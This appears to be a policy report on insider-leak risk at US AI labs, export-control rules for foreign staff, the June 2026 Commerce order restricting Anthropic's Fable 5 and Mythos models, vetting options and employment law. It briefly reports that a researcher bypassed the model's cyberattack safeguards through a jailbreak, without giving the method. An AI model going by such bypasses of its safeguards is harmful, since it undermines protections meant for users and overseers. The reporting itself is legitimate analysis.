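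An invented example shows how little anyone can infer about leaks from the gap. Suppose Chinese labs had a 90% chance of catching up this fast with an insider leak and a 75% chance without one. Seeing them catch up would then multiply the odds of a leak by 1.2 (0.9 divided by 0.75). Someone who had put the chance of a leak at 50% would raise it to about 55%. The better distillation and home-grown research explain the progress, the closer the two chances become, and the less anyone can conclude about a leak.

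It would be stronger evidence of a leak if a Chinese technical report described a US lab's secret method soon after the lab developed it, and the method could not be worked out from the answers of the lab's model. The lab would then have reason to suspect its staff or its security, although two teams can invent the same method independently. Only the lab could make this comparison, because nobody else knows what it has kept secret.

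The size of the distillation campaigns doesn't show that Chinese companies lack insiders at US labs. An insider could supply a training method, and distillation could supply examples to use with it, so a company might want both. A constant gap between US and Chinese models wouldn't prove that nothing had leaked either, because a Chinese lab might have the method but too few chips to make full use of it.

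## Rules for foreign staff, and the ban on access in June 2026

US export law already limits what some foreign employees may learn at work, although it has made little difference to most staff at AI labs. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used that law to bar Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two newest models. The reported reason was that one model's safeguards could be bypassed, and no public account attributes the order to spying by staff. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models at all US labs, and they could return to the idea. The main alternative is to vet employees according to what they can access, but employment law restricts how a lab may do that.

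### How the deemed-export rule works

If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, export law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* gives the example of infrared camera technology, which may require the same licence to share with a Chinese national in the US as to send to China.

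The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), a company can release technology by talking about it, sharing a document or letting someone inspect equipment that reveals it. The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the recipient's country. Published information and research intended for publication are exempt, so a professor can discuss a conference paper with a student of any nationality. According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, the rule exists because people pass on know-how most effectively by working side by side, which is also why tacit knowledge is so hard to protect.

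The rule covers only foreign persons, so it leaves out Chinese-born researchers who have become US citizens or permanent residents, or who have asylum. An employer no longer needs a licence for an employee who gets a green card. The rule mainly affects students and recent arrivals, but some of them remain subject to it for years. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) explains that Chinese and Indian applicants can wait that long for a green card because of per-country limits. A US citizen who emails controlled designs to Shanghai still needs a licence, because that is an ordinary export.

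The State Department's rules for weapons technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are stricter than the Commerce rules. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, ITAR counts every country where a foreign person has ever been a citizen, while the Commerce rules count only the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

| Person working in the US | Commerce rules treat a release as | Weapons rules treat a release as |
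|---|---|---|
| Chinese national on a work visa | An export to China | An export to China |
| Former Chinese national, now a Canadian citizen, on a work visa | An export to Canada | An export to Canada and to China |
| Chinese national with a green card | No export | No export |
| Chinese national with asylum in the US | No export | No export |
| US citizen born in China | No export | No export |

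A Canadian citizen born in Nanjing could therefore work on a controlled chip design as a Canadian, but a rocket company would have to treat the same person as Chinese. If someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at their family, professional and financial ties. It also looks at current employers, and someone on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, counts as that organisation. A visiting professor from a blacklisted university may therefore need a licence even for technology that is otherwise uncontrolled.

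Each licence application covers one person. The company has to describe the job and the technology, and send the person's résumé, including any military service and an explanation of any gaps in work or study. BIS's policy is to approve the application if there is no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users. Nationals of partner countries can sometimes see controlled technology without a licence, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

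Before 2026 little of this applied to AI models. A January 2025 rule extended the controls to model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Lab staff can still come across controlled technical data in a model's answers, for example when they test whether an unreleased model will help to build a biological weapon. Most employees never do this kind of work.

### The ban, from 12 June to 30 June

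On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited labs to show the government their most advanced models before release. According to The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, as Just Security summarises it, administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, but left the idea out of the order because the industry objected. The idea therefore predates the dispute with Anthropic.

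A week after the executive order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against use in cyberattacks. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, an Amazon researcher then found a way to bypass some of the safeguards (a jailbreak), and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it.

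At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which quotes the letter.

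That evening Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic also stopped its foreign staff from using the models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the order as covering all foreign nationals, including its employees. But Lutnick's term was "foreign person", which in export law excludes green-card holders, so the order probably didn't apply to employees with permanent residence.

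Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. More than 150 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, NDTV reported, and Anthropic employees were still debating the reasons for the order. A customer with employees in Canada went to court to overturn it.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. He allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again without a licence, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable 5. That officials made this exception first suggests they did not see those employees as the danger.

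On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. None of these conditions concerns who works at Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

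#### The reported trigger

Most accounts trace the order to the jailbreak. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* gives a different explanation, the concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that this explanation rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

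Even if the second explanation is right, it describes outsiders using the model, which is closer to distillation than to a leak through staff. The order applied to Anthropic's employees because export law restricts people by citizenship and immigration status. A rule that stops a company from serving a foreign customer also stops it from giving a foreign employee the same access, unless the government makes an exception.

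#### Whether the department had the power

Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, say the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as something it could control. BIS had also said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS may have lacked that power in June.

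The department relied partly on a provision about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The lawyers think the models' reported ability to attack computer systems gave it a factual basis for worrying about those services. But they could find no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person worldwide. Under this one, a British engineer in San Francisco needed the same permission as someone in Beijing.

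These arguments matter for staff because a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. If typing a question into a model releases technology, a lab needs permission for every foreign employee who uses a controlled model. Otherwise, the rule covers only people who see the code, the weights or controlled information in the answers. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, so the courts may never decide the issue.

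The effect of a permanent order would depend on how many foreign persons work at each lab, a number no lab publishes. Because BIS accepts only one person per application, a lab with 1,000 such employees would have to file 1,000 applications and keep each person away from the model until BIS decided. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote on the night of the order that a general rule might make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them at every major lab. A general rule would have that effect only if the government refused most licences. The quick exemption for Anthropic's staff suggests it would grant most of them, at least for people it had no particular reason to suspect.

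### Excluding staff by nationality

The simplest rule would bar Chinese nationals, or all foreign persons, from a lab's most sensitive work. Its supporters can point out that Beijing has legal power over its citizens and can put pressure on their relatives at home, and that no background check can predict whether someone will later give in to a threat. The rule is also easy to apply and leaves little to a manager's judgment.

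The weapons industry provides a precedent. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to see weapons data, so rocket companies can't let them do technical work on rockets. Many such companies hire only "US persons" for technical jobs, which also avoids the paperwork for other nationalities. But that legal category includes citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher who said there were Chinese spies at the labs, held up SpaceX as a model of tighter security. The rules that apply to SpaceX would not have covered Linwei Ding when he copied Google's files, or Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI, because both were permanent residents.

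Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that AI companies need much more federal oversight. She argued that a spy does not have to steal a model, because a company's research plans and partners are valuable too (Mint's *AI national security threat*). Her argument applies to anyone who knows the plans, whatever their immigration status.

Exclusion can therefore reduce the risk without making a lab secure, because the remaining staff may also include agents, as in the hypothetical lab of 5,000 people. Excluded staff would also leave with what they already knew, and some would go to competitors abroad. Barring people only from particular tasks limits this harm. Just Security accepts that the State Department's policy may require labs to exclude Chinese nationals from some tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, but argues that they need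 not be barred from using models in general.

### Vetting by level of access

Companies that make chips and aircraft have employed foreign engineers for decades under a technology control plan, a written set of procedures for who may see what. BIS expects such a plan to include management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and regular self-assessment. An AI lab would have to adapt the plan because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Most companies record who opened a file, but the lab would also need to record what people ask its internal models and what the models answer.

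Just Security proposes stricter screening for staff who could do more damage. For most employees, the lab would check only immigration status and whether their name appears on a government list. People who work with unreleased models, or test whether those models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who can move model weights or switch off safeguards would undergo something close to a government security clearance, with checks for foreign influence and money troubles that continue for as long as they hold the job.

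This approach can cover a US citizen as easily as a Chinese national. It might have helped in Ding's case, because he had business ties in China. But he hid them from Google and would probably have hidden them on a questionnaire too. A lab would also need to check travel and outside business against other records and act on what it found.

The hardest part is deciding which contacts matter. The weapons rules offer a model for some transfers. They direct companies to look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their nationals, or business and financial ties. A researcher from Chengdu who visits her parents every spring and talks to old classmates has two of these. A lab that simply counts contacts is in effect screening by origin, and it will flag many Chinese-born US citizens, whom the deemed-export rule deliberately does not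 cover. Asking what the contacts involve, such as whether someone is paying the employee or asking about unreleased work, works better, but it requires trained staff and more intrusive questions.

#### Help from the government

A lab usually cannot find out whether a job applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer, but the government might know. In early June, a week before the Anthropic order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to set up partnerships with "willing" companies. These may include sharing threat intelligence, testing companies' defences and "assisting with personnel vetting".

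The deadline fell in early October, but the agencies do not have to publish what they set up. Companies need not accept the help, and agencies need not offer vetting as part of a partnership. A lab might also have its own reasons to hesitate. Anthropic, for example, was in a dispute with the Pentagon when the June order arrived, so accepting this kind of help would mean taking advice on its staff from a department it was arguing with.

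Employees have more to lose, because if an agency advises a lab against giving someone access and keeps its reasons secret, the person cannot correct a mistake. The memorandum also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. After the collapsed cases of the China Initiative, many Chinese-born researchers would have reason to doubt that the agencies would judge them fairly. An appeal to someone outside the lab who can see the secret evidence would partly address these problems, though it would take longer and the agencies might resist it.

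#### The Security Level 5 Task Force

The Security Level 5 Task Force is drafting a standard for AI labs, named after the top level of RAND's scale, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. The standard calls for graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls, according to Just Security. Vetting at that level would be one part of a much larger programme, because a screened employee can still fall for a phishing email.

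A common standard would address Aschenbrenner's point that no lab will accept the burden of tight security alone. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, describes this as a race to the bottom and finds that the labs' public commitments fall well short. Google DeepMind, for example, planned to raise security only to the second level for a model that could help cause mass casualties, which would not protect the model against insiders. The objection to a common standard, as to a guarded site, is that some staff would leave for companies with looser rules.

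### What employment law allows

A lab must comply with both export law, which governs what an employee may see, and employment law, which governs whom it may reject. BIS tells companies worried about discrimination rules that its regulations do not cover employment matters. A company may hire any foreign person with permission to work, but it must get a licence before showing them controlled technology.

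Federal law bars employers from discriminating by national origin. It also bars most employers from rejecting US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders because of their citizenship status. People on temporary work visas do not have this second protection. A lab could therefore probably decline to hire anyone on a temporary visa, but a policy of rejecting only Chinese nationals would invite a claim that the lab was using citizenship as a cover for national-origin discrimination. Rejecting US citizens because they were born in China would plainly be illegal. California law also bars discrimination by ancestry and limits when employers may treat people differently because of their immigration status.

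Federal law allows employers to discriminate by citizenship when a statute, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A lab that excluded Chinese nationals on its own initiative would therefore run a greater legal risk than one following an order, so a ban would be more likely to come from the federal government than from the labs.

A company can get into legal trouble by being stricter than export law requires. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying and refusing to hire them. SpaceX had said that export controls allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders, but the controls treat refugees and people with asylum the same as those two groups. The company denied discriminating and argued that the proceedings were unconstitutional. The department dropped the case in early 2025,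 after the change of administration, so no judge ruled on the hiring policy. In April 2023 General Motors had paid $365,000 to settle a related complaint about asking green-card holders for a foreign passport during export checks.

California also regulates background reports. If an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character and associations, it must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let them ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

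A report that reveals how investigators identify recruiters would help the recruiters. But the right to a copy of the report also protects people from errors, which are likely for Chinese researchers because so many have the same name when it is written in Roman letters. An investigator could easily attribute one person's travel or employer to another, and often only the subject of the report would notice.

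Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for a small set of defined jobs. Either change would remove Lyons's obstacle, but it would also remove the check on mistakes unless Congress created another.

### The cost of restricting foreign staff

The best evidence on how companies respond to limits on foreign workers comes from *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* by Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. In 2004 the yearly cap on new H-1B visas for skilled workers fell from 195,000 to 65,000. The cut affected companies that had relied heavily on the visas more than others, so Glennon compared how the two groups' foreign offices grew afterwards.

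Companies that use many visas may differ from others in ways that also make them expand abroad, so Glennon also used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008. Applications exceeded the cap so quickly in those years that the government drew winners at random, and some companies lost more workers than others by chance. Both methods showed that companies responded by hiring abroad, especially in research-intensive work and in China, India and Canada.

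For every 10 visas the government refused, multinational companies hired about four people in their foreign offices on average, and the most international companies hired about nine. The restriction therefore moved much of the work abroad instead of giving it to Americans.

Visa limits can increase the risk of leaks. A researcher who cannot get a visa to work in Seattle may end up doing the same job for the same company in Beijing, where the Chinese state can more easily reach both the person and the office.

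Glennon's figures come from the 2000s and from all kinds of multinational companies, so they are a rough guide to AI labs. They also measure the effects of limits on entering the country, and a ban on access would work differently. The June order applied to foreign persons anywhere, so Anthropic could not have avoided it by moving an engineer to Toronto. Under a permanent version, a lab could give its foreign staff less sensitive work or lose them to another employer, possibly a Chinese one. Glennon did not estimate how many would leave.

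Surveys give some idea of how visa rules affect the supply of future researchers. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed capping student stays at four years, less than most doctorates take. Kraus reports that, of the international students who planned to do a doctorate and stay in the US, 18% said they would "definitely" not have chosen to study there under such a rule, and another 31% said "probably" not. Such answers are weak evidence of what people would do, and Kraus adds that early government data showed a smaller fall in student numbers than some had expected. In a 2021 survey, 69% of AI researchers in the US said visa and immigration problems were seriously obstructing good research.

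Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets, but thinks closer vetting and better cybersecurity are cheaper ways to prevent it than keeping people out. He adds that China is already so close behind that it would gain only a limited amount by copying. This is the weaker part of his case, because a country with fewer chips gains a good deal from any method that makes training cheaper, however small the gap. Some American workers might also earn more if fewer foreigners competed for their jobs, although Kraus points out that immigrants start companies and create jobs.

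### Rules since October 2026

The rules the government has made public since October deal with chips and model safety, not with who works at the labs. In mid-November BIS announced controls on remote access to advanced AI chips in data centres outside China. Chinese companies had been using remote access to avoid the ban on selling them the hardware (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). The controls restrict which companies can rent computing power and don't change the position of Chinese nationals who work at US labs.

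On 3 December the White House set dates for the safety commitments that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had made in its AI accord. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the announced commitments concerns the nationality or vetting of staff.

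The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies can see the government's framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Employees and job applicants therefore cannot find out whether the framework includes conditions on foreign staff.
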